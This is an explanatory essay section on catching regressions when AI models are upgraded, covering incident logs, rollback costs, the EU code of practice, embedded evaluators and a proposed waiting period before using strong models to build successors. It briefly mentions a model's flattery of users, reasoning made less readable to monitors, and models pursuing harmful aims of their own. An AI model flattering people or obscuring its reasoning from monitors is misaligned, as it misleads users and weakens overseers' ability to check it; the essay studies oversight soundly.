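Users find faults that developers' tests don't cover. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log, records an investigation into degraded answers from some Claude models that September. Anthropic had identified the causes and put fixes in place by 12 September, and it closed the incident five days later. One of the faults also affected Claude Opus 3, an older model. This suggests the cause was something the models shared, which comparing two versions of a model might not reveal.

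People report only some of the problems they notice. OpenAI therefore has AI judges search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, then consider whether ChatGPT caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's published rules for its models. OpenAI uses mood only to choose which conversations to inspect and does not train models to improve users' moods. This matters because training on users' approval contributed to the flattery problem in 2025.

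Neither complaints nor bad moods reveal an error that the user doesn't notice, such as a fluent mistranslation.

### Keeping the old system, and deciding when to go back

Keeping the old system running lets a developer restore it within hours and lets outsiders repeat earlier tests on it. But it also takes computing power and staff time, and it keeps the old system's known security faults in service.

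Restoring the old system also harms users. In the worked example, it would fix 30,000 failures a day and bring back 100,000, so it makes sense only if the failures the replacement introduced are on average more than 3.3 times as harmful as the ones it fixed. That could easily be true if the old system left words untranslated and the new one invents instructions for taking medicine.

A developer should therefore decide before release which failures would justify withdrawal. A usable condition specifies an event, a threshold and an action. For example, a translation company might restore the old system if reviewers confirm more than five medical instructions with reversed meanings in 100,000 checked translations. After release, good average scores and the cost of switching back make it tempting to explain away each failure.

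### What the EU code says about upgrades

Developers of the most advanced models who signed the EU's code of practice have made a similar promise. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must report to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. If the risks become unacceptable, they must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. The code also lists staged access as an example of a safety measure.

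The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

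Independent outside evaluators must normally test a new model before release. A developer can skip this for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already passed a full assessment. Three conditions apply:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and risk-related ability, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
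- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

None of these conditions mentions architecture, so a new design does not by itself rule out the exemption. Most new frontier models would fail the second condition because they are more capable. But a developer might switch to a cheaper design with the same test scores and less visible reasoning. Whether the exemption applied would then depend on the third condition. If the developer monitors the model's reasoning as a safety measure, the reduced visibility should count as a known difference. If nobody has measured the reduction, the developer could claim not to know of any difference.

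Other parts of the code do mention architecture. Developers must describe a model's design in their report and explain how it differs from their other models. They must also tell the AI Office about developments that materially change the risks. The code's examples include reasoning that people find harder to read and novel architectures that improve capability or efficiency. The AI Office should therefore learn about a change in architecture even if no outside evaluator tests the model.

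Updates to a released model can also require a new assessment. If a deliberate change seriously undermines the earlier justification, the developer must complete the assessment before releasing the change. But the code covers large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons or the loss of human control over a model, so it usually wouldn't apply to a rise in ordinary mistranslations. Developers must report how scores compare across model versions, but they can report averages without counting negative flips.

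### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators often see only what a developer sends them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it would give six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

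Evaluators with this access could examine comparisons that companies rarely publish, such as which requests a new model fails but its predecessor handled. Their access still depends on the companies' consent.

METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report about the danger of its models automating AI research. METR then issued a second version of the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, so outside review can influence what a developer publishes.

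METR's October 2026 review of a later Anthropic risk report covered the danger that the company's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An assurance based on limited abilities may not apply to a more capable successor, so each replacement would need fresh evidence.

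### A waiting period, and the objections

Models now help to build their successors, so a fault in one could affect the next before anyone finds it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years, models went from hardly being able to program to producing most of the leading AI companies' software. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal also included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training.

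Some of the faults described earlier would have shown up within that time. The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints took place over 47 days, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within a week. But the habit of mentioning goblins became obvious only over several generations of OpenAI's models. All of these faults surfaced in products with many users, so a model that only a few testers can use during the wait would reveal less.

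Delay is a serious objection to any rule that keeps a better system from the public. In the worked example, each day's delay in releasing the replacement would leave users with 70,000 avoidable failures, or 4.2 million over 60 days. Amodei's wait would apply to building the next model, so it need not keep the current one from users. But the wait would slow research, including safety research, and developers not subject to the law could use the time to catch up.

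The cost of these checks is easier to justify for the largest developers than for small ones. The EU code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, which also need computing power and specialist staff. Qualified evaluators are also scarce. If a developer searches early and finds none, it can go ahead without them, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty. This exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but it weakens the requirement when demand for evaluators is highest.

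High costs also help established companies by keeping smaller rivals out. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic would have less to fear from expensive rules than a new competitor would. That is a reason to examine how the rules are written, but it does not show that the checks are useless.

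A law can reduce the advantage by applying only to the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. But the AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the same experts warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, developers far behind the leading companies could face the same obligations.
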